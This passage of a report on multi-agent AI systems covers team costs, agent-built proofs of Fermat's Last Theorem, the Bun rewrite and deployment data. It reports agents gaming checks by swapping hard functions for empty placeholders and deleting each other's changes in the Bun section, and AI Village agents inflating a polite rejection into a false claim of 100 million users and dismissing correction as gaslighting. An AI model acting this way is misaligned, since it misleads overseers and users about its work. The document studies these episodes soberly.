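Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only the gain of 7.3 points for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort was statistically significant (p = 0.005). It would remain significant after a standard correction for four comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125. In the other three comparisons, teams may have helped by too little to detect with 50 applications. For Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, the measured gain was 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3. If that gain is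 real, it cost an extra $98 per application.

For GPT-6 Sol at medium effort, the team was reasonable value. It added 7.3 points for $1.85, about 25 cents a point, and took no longer. Raising the single agent to maximum effort added 11.4 points for $3.60, about 32 cents a point, and tripled the time. Switching to a single Opus 5.5 agent at medium effort added 13.9 points for $2.86, about 21 cents a point. Vals AI ran each setup only once, so the exact ranking by cost per point could easily change.

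Most of the extra money went on rereading, because each subagent has its own history and copy of the specification. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, compared with 55 million for a single agent.

As the lead, GPT-6 Sol split an application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes. Opus 5.5 usually described how the parts would fit together first, then started builders and testers in successive waves. This made the work sequential again, which helps explain why Opus 5.5's teams were slower than its single agents.

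### Wide searches and hard mathematics

The parts of a web application have to fit together, but agents searching software for flaws barely depend on each other's work. If one agent misses a flaw, the others can still find theirs. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. A team of 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. It found 266 vulnerabilities and used 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each searching its own section of code, found 21 and used 6.5 million.

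The team used about 100,000 tokens per vulnerability, and the independent agents used about 310,000. Much of the difference comes from where they looked. Anthropic had confined the independent agents to the core code, while the team could search anywhere and made roughly half of its finds outside the core. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods to use a comparable number of tokens per find. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so the team missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. This is a reason to use both methods when the goal is to find as many flaws as possible.

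In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of organising agents on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. All the agents ran GPT-6.1 Sol. Independent agents solved 8 of the problems (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and a phased organisation solved 18 (78%).

Lattimer and colleagues explain the result with what they call "idea basins". Collaborating agents tend to settle early on one line of reasoning and stay with it. Their phased system explores alternatives and has a team check each promising answer, so it gets the benefit of collaboration without committing to the first plausible idea.

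The base model was the same throughout, so the possible explanations for the differences in solve rate are organisation, computation and chance. With only 23 problems, chance could account for the step from 57% for the team of four (approximate 95% interval 37% to 74%) to 78% for the phased system (58% to 90%). Chance is a poor explanation for the whole rise from 35% to 78%. The solve rates do not separate the effect of organisation from that of extra computation, and a single agent might also have solved more problems with a larger budget.

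A second experiment by Lattimer and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of organisation. They arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams for a task called ProgramLab. The better structure gained up to 13 points, but which one was better depended on the task.

### Many agents on one codebase

Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. To change the game, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it into the main version.

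In the runs with 80 agents, groups running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and groups running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few of them because the changes often conflicted. Groups running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files.

The games were bad in every case, with baffling interfaces and a pace unsuited to human players. Instructions that set up specialised teams or made one agent chief executive made little difference. Anthropic attributes the poor quality to the models' lack of taste in game design, which better coordination would not fix. So although the merge rates show that newer models get in each other's way less, they are not evidence that 80 agents build a better game than one.

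### Do better base models make teams unnecessary?

Many teams exist to make up for the weaknesses of a single agent. A subagent with a separate context helps when the main agent loses track of a long history, and a checker helps when the main agent overlooks its own mistakes. If better models have fewer of these weaknesses, the extra agents may use more computation without improving the results.

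Some of the apparent benefit of teams may also come from using more tokens. In June 2025, Anthropic analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance by itself. It concluded that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on a problem. If so, a single agent that could make good use of a much longer history might do as well as a team.

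Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) recommends starting with one agent. It describes companies that spent months building elaborate teams of agents, then found that better instructions to a single agent produced equivalent results. Teams typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as single agents for equivalent tasks. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. The guide therefore advises developers to have one agent plan, code and test a feature.

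The same guide recommends a team in three situations: when irrelevant information would clutter the main agent's context, when tasks can run in parallel, and when parts of the work need different tools or instructions. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) emphasizes the first, arguing that a subagent's main value is keeping information out of the orchestrator's context and that its speed matters less. The benefit of a less cluttered context could shrink as models get better at handling long histories.

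In March 2026, Anthropic described how one of its engineers simplified a team of agents after a new model came out. The original system, built around Opus 4.5, had a planner, a generator that wrote code and an evaluator that tested the result. Its first task was to build a program for making video games. The team cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but its program worked, while the characters in the single agent's version did not respond to the controls.

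With Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the work into short stages and ran the evaluator once at the end. The evaluator was now unnecessary for tasks the new model handled reliably, but it still found problems in the parts of a build at the edge of the model's ability. The engineer also kept the planner, because without it the generator built a program with fewer features. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) advises removing parts of a scaffold that a better model no longer needs. Even so, it reports that subagents improved Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs.

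Later results suggest that teams are not about to become obsolete. GPT-6 Sol gained significantly from a team at medium effort, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved more than twice as many hard mathematics problems under the phased organisation as with independent agents. Both models are much stronger than those Kim and colleagues tested. Sonnet 5's work on shared files suggests that better models can also make better team members.

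Some developers now view teams more favourably. Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against multi-agent systems in 2025, but Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports success with teams in which only one agent changes the code and the others review or advise. A reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, about 58% of them severe. Review works best when the reviewer starts without the writer's history, because it has less text to process and does not inherit the writer's assumptions. A copy of the same model can therefore be a useful reviewer if it has a different context.

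Cognition sells these systems, and a count of bugs found does not show how many a single agent would have caught with the same extra computation. Yan is less positive about loosely organised groups of agents that negotiate with each other, calling them "mostly a distraction". His view fits the file conflicts that Mieczkowski and colleagues observed.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the task stays the same. On a fixed task, a better model can remove the need for a team. For example, Opus 5.5 alone scored 91.5% on the web applications for which GPT-6 Sol benefited from subagents. But people tend to give better models harder tasks, and a single agent may again fail often enough on those for a team to help. A team can also be faster. Amdahl's limit on the speedup depends on how much of the work can be divided, so several agents can finish a divisible job sooner even if each could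 do it alone.

Whether a team is worth its price also depends on the value of a better result. Few customers would pay an extra $98 to raise the score of a routine web application by 3.4 points. But a mathematician stuck on a problem for a year might pay ten times the cost of a single agent for a better chance of a proof.

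## Large projects completed by agents

In 2026, teams of agents finished several projects that would have taken people a year or more, including a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Most of the information about these projects comes from the companies that ran them, which usually also sell the models. Each report describes a single success in detail. The reports show that agents can complete very large jobs when a computer can check every part of the work, but they give little idea of how often such attempts fail.

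### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages, so the agents had a known proof to follow. Formalising a proof means rewriting it, in this case in a language called Lean, so precisely that a computer can check every step. The writer has to fill in everything that a human author skips as obvious or takes from earlier papers.

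Anthropic published the first complete formalisation in September 2026. Dozens of agents running an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 had worked on it from 7 to 17 August. They produced about 6 billion output tokens and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that one of its researchers, Tianyi Peng, designed with colleagues at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group, describes the key idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

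Suppose theorem A follows from two smaller statements, B and C. One agent proves A in Lean, assuming B and C are true. Other agents can start on B and C immediately, or split them further. The platform marks A as proved once every statement it depends on has been proved. Each statement and each proof has its own file, so agents rarely need to edit the same one.

If a proof relies on a lemma (a supporting theorem) that turns out to be false, the work on that proof may be wasted. Lean doesn't reveal this problem in advance, because it rejects faulty proofs of the lemma but doesn't show that no proof exists. Agents therefore usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a case from the last day in which one agent argued that a lemma was correct and approved it. Another agent then worked through a specific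 case and found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof that relied on the lemma.

People did almost no mathematics during the run. They wrote the one-line statement of the goal, and Peng occasionally set priorities, such as finishing a theorem by Barry Mazur soon. People had contributed more before the run. Peng's group had built the platform, and the agents adapted 106 files from two existing projects. One of these projects, led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London and funded until 2029, aims to formalise the same theorem as the run.

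Buzzard reviewed the result and confirmed that it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. He also considers such proofs "robust enough to be built upon". His own project aims instead for a readable library of general results that other mathematicians can reuse. Anthropic's proof is hard to reuse, as Claude itself wrote in an assessment that the company published. About a fifth of the lines duplicate material elsewhere in the proof. Upgrading to a newer version of Lean changed 26% of the proof files, and many needed individual repairs. Several famous theorems appear only in the special cases that the proof requires.

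### A thousand agents in 29 hours

Two months later, Anthropic repeated the project with a much larger team. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a "toy experiment" to find out whether agents could manage without Prove2Me or a researcher.

| | Published September 2026 | Published November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal, similar to Fable 5.1 | Early version of Fable 5.2 |
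| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | General database and code repository |
| Direction during the run | Occasional priorities from a researcher | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |

One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. Anthropic told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. Agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. They wrote proofs in their own branches of a shared code repository, then submitted them to the main branch, where an automatic grader checked them.

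Anthropic gave the team 60 statements to prove: the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, each with a one-line description. It also supplied the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 proved lemmas from the first formalisation.

The second run was about nine times as fast because it used roughly a third as many tokens and wrote them roughly three times as fast. If "dozens" means about 50, the second team had 20 times as many agents, but its writing rate only tripled. Some agents were presumably waiting for Lean to check their work or for others to finish the parts they needed.

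The second team may have needed fewer tokens for at least three reasons: a better model, a better way of organising the work, and the material it received in advance. The experiment cannot separate their effects. The milestones and definitions probably saved more effort than the 47 lemmas, because a good list of milestones removes much of the planning and a mistake in a definition can spoil every theorem that depends on it.

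The second proof is shorter only partly because it has less duplication. Without its automatically generated boilerplate and copied lines, the first proof would still have had at least 8 million lines, about four times as many as the second.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

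Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean. People were more involved than in either Fermat run. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and includes the blueprint that the agents received at the start. Huxiu, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that Axiom's system divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

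The work exposed 34 significant problems in the published record, besides many small errors such as misprints. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu reports that a step in John Walter's 1986 proof fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem that fills the gap. The theorem was true even though its proof was wrong, as Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, so mathematicians had relied on it for 40 years without a valid proof.

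### Rewriting Bun

Bun is a set of tools for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, because the Rust compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. Agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 took 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

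He first spent three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, he started on all 1,448. Up to 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong.

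About two minutes into the full run, agents began using commands that hid or deleted each other's unfinished changes. Sumner had Claude ban those commands in the instructions, then split the agents among four copies of the code. The first complete draft did not work. Fixing one structural problem revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents divided up and corrected. They then worked through failures in Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks.

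Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when he saw a problem. He worked more like a full-time manager than Peng, who commented only occasionally. Willison (2026) reports that Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June and that hardly anyone noticed, which is a good result for a rewrite meant to leave Bun's behaviour unchanged.

### What the projects cost

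Willison estimates that the Bun rewrite cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's customer prices. Employing three engineers for a year at $200,000 each would have cost $600,000, so the rewrite was probably cheaper than having engineers do it, even counting Sumner's time.

*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives prices of $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1 and $40 for Fable 5.2. At those prices, the output of the two Fermat runs would have cost about $300,000 and $80,000. The full cost was higher, because agents read far more than they write. The Bun agents' 690 million output tokens would account for about a fifth of that project's $165,000 cost. If the Fermat agents read as much relative to what they wrote, the two runs would have cost roughly $1.4 million and $380,000. Anthropic did not pay customer prices, so its own expense was probably lower.

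Wages may have been a large part of the classification's cost, given the number of people involved. All these projects had backers who could afford a large bill without knowing whether the agents would succeed. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to pay. Its announcement of the new models, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), lists the second Fermat proof among their achievements.

Smaller results cost much less. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's Three Primes Theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

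### The role of automatic checking

Nobody could read 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. If each of the 29,511 theorems in the first Fermat proof had a 0.1% chance of containing an undetected error, about 30 would contain one, and a single error could invalidate the whole proof. Because Lean checks every step, an agent can use another agent's theorem without reading its proof. Agents can also use the check to see immediately whether their work is finished.

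A proof checker cannot verify that the theorem is the one people wanted. Anthropic therefore used a separate program to compare the final statement with an independently written version. Anthropic also recompiled all the theorems together, because Prove2Me had checked each proof separately. The result also passed a second checker written in another programming language.

Proof checkers can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that the security company found in Lean. Two ways of evaluating the same piece of text gave different answers, and one can prove anything from such a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. Anthropic's proof is unlikely to depend on such an error, since two independently written checkers would have to miss it.

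Software tests offer weaker protection than Lean, because they cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. In Bun, reviewing agents caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice. When Sumner asked the agents to make the code compile, some did so by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders. He stopped this by telling the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

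Machine checks can support new discoveries as well as known proofs. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 OpenAI agents, directed by mathematicians, found a case in which the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow break down. This solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the proof checker Lean confirmed the result.

None of these cases shows how well a large team works when no program can judge the result. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) found that communicating agents did better than independent ones when they had enough computation and clear feedback, but that independent agents may do better without a clear measure of progress. The fantasy games that Anthropic's groups of agents built are a discouraging example, because no program could test whether a game was enjoyable.

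### Failed attempts and single agents

A published success does not show how many attempts came before it. The failed starts on Fermat's Last Theorem suggest that success was far from automatic. Martin also reports that, in preparation for the second run, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its runs with 100 agents on one shared machine. Those failures don't measure how often agents fail at the mathematics, because they came from a lack of memory, disk space or processing power, which separate machines later solved.

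The failure rate matters to anyone who wants to copy these projects, but companies have little reason to publicise failed attempts. If only one in five attempts succeeded and each cost $380,000, a successful proof would cost $1.9 million on average.

The reports also don't compare a team with a single agent given the same budget. A team clearly saved time on Fermat's Last Theorem. At 100 tokens a second, a single agent would need more than seven months just to write the 2 billion tokens that the second team produced in 28.7 hours. It might need fewer tokens, though, because it wouldn't have to coordinate with other agents.

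In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of parallel agents will bring dramatic gains in capability. These projects do not show whether a team can prove anything that a single agent could not prove with more time. Researchers could test this with fewer resources on a theorem the size of Vinogradov's, by giving a team and a single agent the same number of tokens and letting the single agent run for as long as it needs.

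## How deployed agent systems are used

Few people use agents for anything as large as the Fermat proof. Most records of everyday use come from companies that sell agents. These records show that people use agents for short tasks, often in software, and approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Most organisations run their agents separately from one another and only inside the organisation. Agents with different owners have barely begun to deal with each other.

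### Short turns

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on the company's own records from late 2025 and early 2026. The company could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, and it also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its programming interface (API). Claude classified the records because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

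A turn in Claude Code runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat as new users arrived. Anthropic takes this growth as a sign that the agent is working alone for longer, but nearly all other turns hardly changed in length. Turn length is also only a rough measure of independence, because a faster model or several subagents can do the same work in less time.

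Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The share varies widely between sources. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) finds that computer and mathematical work made up 30% of queries to Comet, the search company Perplexity's browser agent. It made up 58% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, and 92% of downloads of public agent tools.

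Part of the difference arises because people who download tool packages are mostly developers. The sources also count different things. An agent that edits code may make hundreds of calls in one task, while an agent that books a restaurant needs only a few. Counting calls or tokens therefore makes software look more dominant than counting tasks or customers would.

### Approving and interrupting

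New users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for problems instead. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

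On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. This is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was less common on highly complex tasks, where it might matter most, than on the simplest ones (67% of calls versus 87%). Calls that appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8% of the total, or about 8,000 in the sample.

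A person in the loop may not provide much supervision. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. Users do review plans more carefully, rejecting 39% of those that Claude presents before it starts work.

Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after seeing 50 or more requests.

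The company was promoting the automated check. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose by clicking "approve", and people might be more careful with a real customer database. But the decline over a session looks like fatigue, which would affect real work too.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Its February figures on human involvement therefore date from when the product asked a person by default, and human involvement could well be lower now.

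### Tools that read and tools that act

A company's usage logs cover only its own customers. To look across companies, Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, counted the tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol. There were 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools by what they let an agent do, and human experts agreed with 81% of its decisions.

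| What the tool does | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Analyses or plans | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Changes something | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending a payment, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Packages that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer accounted for much of the rise.

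The 65% measures what agents are equipped to do. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 servers and assumed that each installation used every tool on the server once. If a browser package contains eight tools that click or type and two that read the page, one installation counts as eight uses of action tools, even if the agent only reads. The figures also leave out private tools and the connectors built into chatbots, and they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

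The method works better for spotting trends early. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their chatbots. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The Institute tracks such tools in collaboration with the Bank of England, which wants to know how agents may affect the financial system.

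Two trends could make the census less useful. A browser tool can order groceries or move money, so its popularity is weak evidence of what agents do with it. Agents may also write more of their own tools and never publish them. In February 2026, 62% of new servers showed signs that a coding agent had helped write them, up from 6% in January 2025.

### What companies disclose about their products

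*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents on the market at the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to carry out general tasks with limited supervision and have either wide public interest or a major developer. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product from public information. Twelve are chat applications, 13 are business platforms and five mainly operate a browser or a device. US companies make 21 of the 30, and Chinese companies make five.

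Almost all the products run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Nine let the customer choose between providers, so an outsider can't tell from the product's name which base model it is using.

Eight of the fields concern safety, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across the 30 products. Only ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a safety report on the agent itself, as opposed to its base model. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the 30 products operate at the highest levels of autonomy, and only four of those disclose any safety evaluation of the agent.

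The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had already found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about their safety. An empty field in the index is weak evidence about the product, because a company may run tests and keep the results private. For the later edition, the researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.

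Outsiders also have difficulty recognising these agents. Six of the products identify themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent was the only product that signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from. A website trying to count visits from agents would therefore miss many of them.

### Mostly separate agents in one organisation

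The Index describes products for sale, but businesses may use them in very different ways. For their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues asked about this at a selection of companies, including online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that sell agents. Two uses were common. Employees use agents to write code, do research or manage schedules, and a person or a program can check the output. Companies also use agents to deal with customers, but restrict them to narrow jobs such as extracting information from submitted documents.

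Deliberately built teams of agents are rare outside coding products. Some customer-service systems have a router that passes a query to a specialist agent, but often only one agent is active at a time and it receives the whole conversation. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen a company deliberately connect agents across several departments. Employees' agents sometimes affect each other by accident when they edit the same documents or calendars.

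A company's first contact with outside agents often comes through its customers. People can run personal agents such as OpenClaw without anyone's approval, and these agents have begun to use companies' online services. An agent that a company deployed to answer people may then be answering another agent.

These findings come from conversations with selected firms, for which the report thanks ten people, so they cannot show how common each practice is. The Index is consistent with them, though, since 20 of its 30 products support MCP for tools but only six support A2A for contact between agents. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% were at least experimenting with agents. That figure includes companies with only a single trial, so there could still be very few working teams of agents.

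### The AI Village

Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes a group of agents that has worked in public since 1 April 2025. The agents are models from several companies, each with a computer, an email account and access to a shared group chat. The charity that runs the project usually sets a new goal each week, such as organising an event, and seldom intervenes. The agents need permission to contact strangers, because they often overestimated how useful their messages would be to the recipients.

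The Village began with four agents. After a year it had more than 15, working four hours each weekday at a total cost of around $10,000 a month, or roughly $8 per agent per hour. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich later reported 27 agents working eight hours a day.

Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer and describes how the agents came to treat errors as facts. They had built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and they offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which was probably automatic. The agents recorded the reply as a sign that the tool was useful and repeated this in later messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

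The way the agents store memories makes such errors more likely. After every 40 actions, an agent writes a note of what it wants to keep and starts again with a fresh context. The note may include a conclusion without the doubts that went with it, and other agents then build on that conclusion. In another case, the agents spent a day looking for a document that had never existed. When people told them this, they pointed to the records of their own search and treated the correction as gaslighting.

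Kozobarich chose striking episodes from more than a year of activity, so they don't show how often agents make such mistakes. The Village also has no customers or managers who would have complained about the Heifer claim. But the organisers have released the full transcripts to researchers, who can measure how often these errors occur, which outsiders cannot do with Anthropic's usage records.

### A market run by agents

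In December 2025, Anthropic let agents trade real belongings for 69 of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated in a chat channel for a week without checking back with the employee. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

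Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

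Employees rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic warns that people with weaker agents may not realise they are getting worse deals.

That warning goes somewhat beyond the experiment. Goods and money changed hands only in one of the all-Opus markets, so nobody lost real money because of a weak agent. The employees judged the Haiku deals as hypothetical results, and someone who had actually received $38 for a bike might compare prices and notice. The evidence for the price differences is stronger, because Anthropic assigned the models at random. If such differences also occur in commercial markets, customer complaints would be a poor way to detect them, since customers rarely see what another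 agent would have obtained.

The market was also simpler than trade between companies. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic ran every agent and kept all the records.

### What a regulator could find out

A regulator might want to know how many insurers process claims with models from more than one company, and whether those systems can pay a claim without a person's approval.

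The AI Agent Index would help identify products to ask about, along with their makers and, in many cases, the models they use. It would not show which insurers had bought the products, and it would omit systems that insurers had built for themselves.

Model companies have more detailed records, but each sees only the requests to its own models. If an insurer's orchestrator runs on GPT and its checking agent runs on Claude, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can tell from its own records how the whole system works. Even when all the requests go to Claude, Anthropic cannot reliably group separate API requests into sessions. It may see a request to pay a claim without knowing whether the insurer's software holds the payment until an employee approves it. In its February study, Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered had taken place.

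A census of public tools would show whether payment tools were becoming more common, but an insurer's own payment tool would probably be private and so not counted. Stein could use internet addresses to map downloads for only 528 servers with action tools. About half of those downloads were in the United States, but an address does not identify the business behind it, as a register of users would.

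The insurer is the best source on permissions, but even its knowledge may be incomplete. Staufer and colleagues give the example of Breeze, an agent platform from the software company HubSpot. The customer sets up the agent and decides whether its actions need approval, while the platform automatically chooses an OpenAI model. The customer cannot inspect that model, and HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will use the agent.

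The regulator would therefore have to question insurers and their suppliers directly. Stein recommends using tool counts to decide where to look first, then following up with interviews, surveys and usage data. Of these sources, the Institute's work with the Bank of England is the closest to an official count, and it counts tools that agents could use.

To measure scale, the regulator would also have to decide what to count. Anthropic's second Fermat run had 1,000 agents, one owner and one base model, and it lasted 29 hours. A yearly survey could count the run as 1,000 agents or as one system. If the survey covered only systems running on the day it was taken, it could miss the run.

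## How earlier forecasts compare with what happened

Since 2019, researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters have made many predictions about AI agents that are specific enough to check. Most of them underestimated how quickly agents would improve at tasks with checkable answers. Executives expected agents to be used more in 2025 than they were, while forecasting panels expected too little use. Forecasters who expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026 were right.

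### Drexler's prediction of AI services

In 2019, the engineer K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected advanced AI to be a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text. Many writers at the time instead imagined a single agent with its own goals that could do anything a person can. Drexler thought the services would together cover as many tasks as such an agent could. Developing new services is also a task, so services could gradually automate AI research too.

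Drexler was right that advanced systems would have many parts. The heating company's report needed a search engine, a data program and a separate checker, and developers now have standard protocols for connecting such parts. AI companies also use agents for a growing share of their own research.

He was mostly wrong to expect developers to build different services for different tasks. One general base model can now plan a report, write the code for it and check the result. Small specialised orchestrators exist, but they depend on large general models.

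Drexler allowed for broad knowledge inside a service. He argued that a good translation service would need to know a great deal about the world, even though it only turned one text into another. A subagent instructed to compare figures with their sources fits that description. But only its instructions and permissions keep it to that task, and the same model could search for security flaws if someone changed them. Drexler gave no dates, so his forecast can't be judged on how fast he expected progress to be.

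### The forecasts and their outcomes

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own and those of LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events). *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) grades well-known public predictions. The table's time-horizon forecasts come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and *METR Time Horizons*, an article from early 2026. "Too slow" means that events moved faster than the forecast.

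| Subject | Who and when | Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Drexler, 2019 | Advanced AI will consist of many specialised services | Systems have many parts, mostly built on general models | Half right |
| Capability | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI will solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054 (median) | OpenAI's agents settled the Navier-Stokes problem in 2026, with a proof that Lean confirmed | Far too slow |
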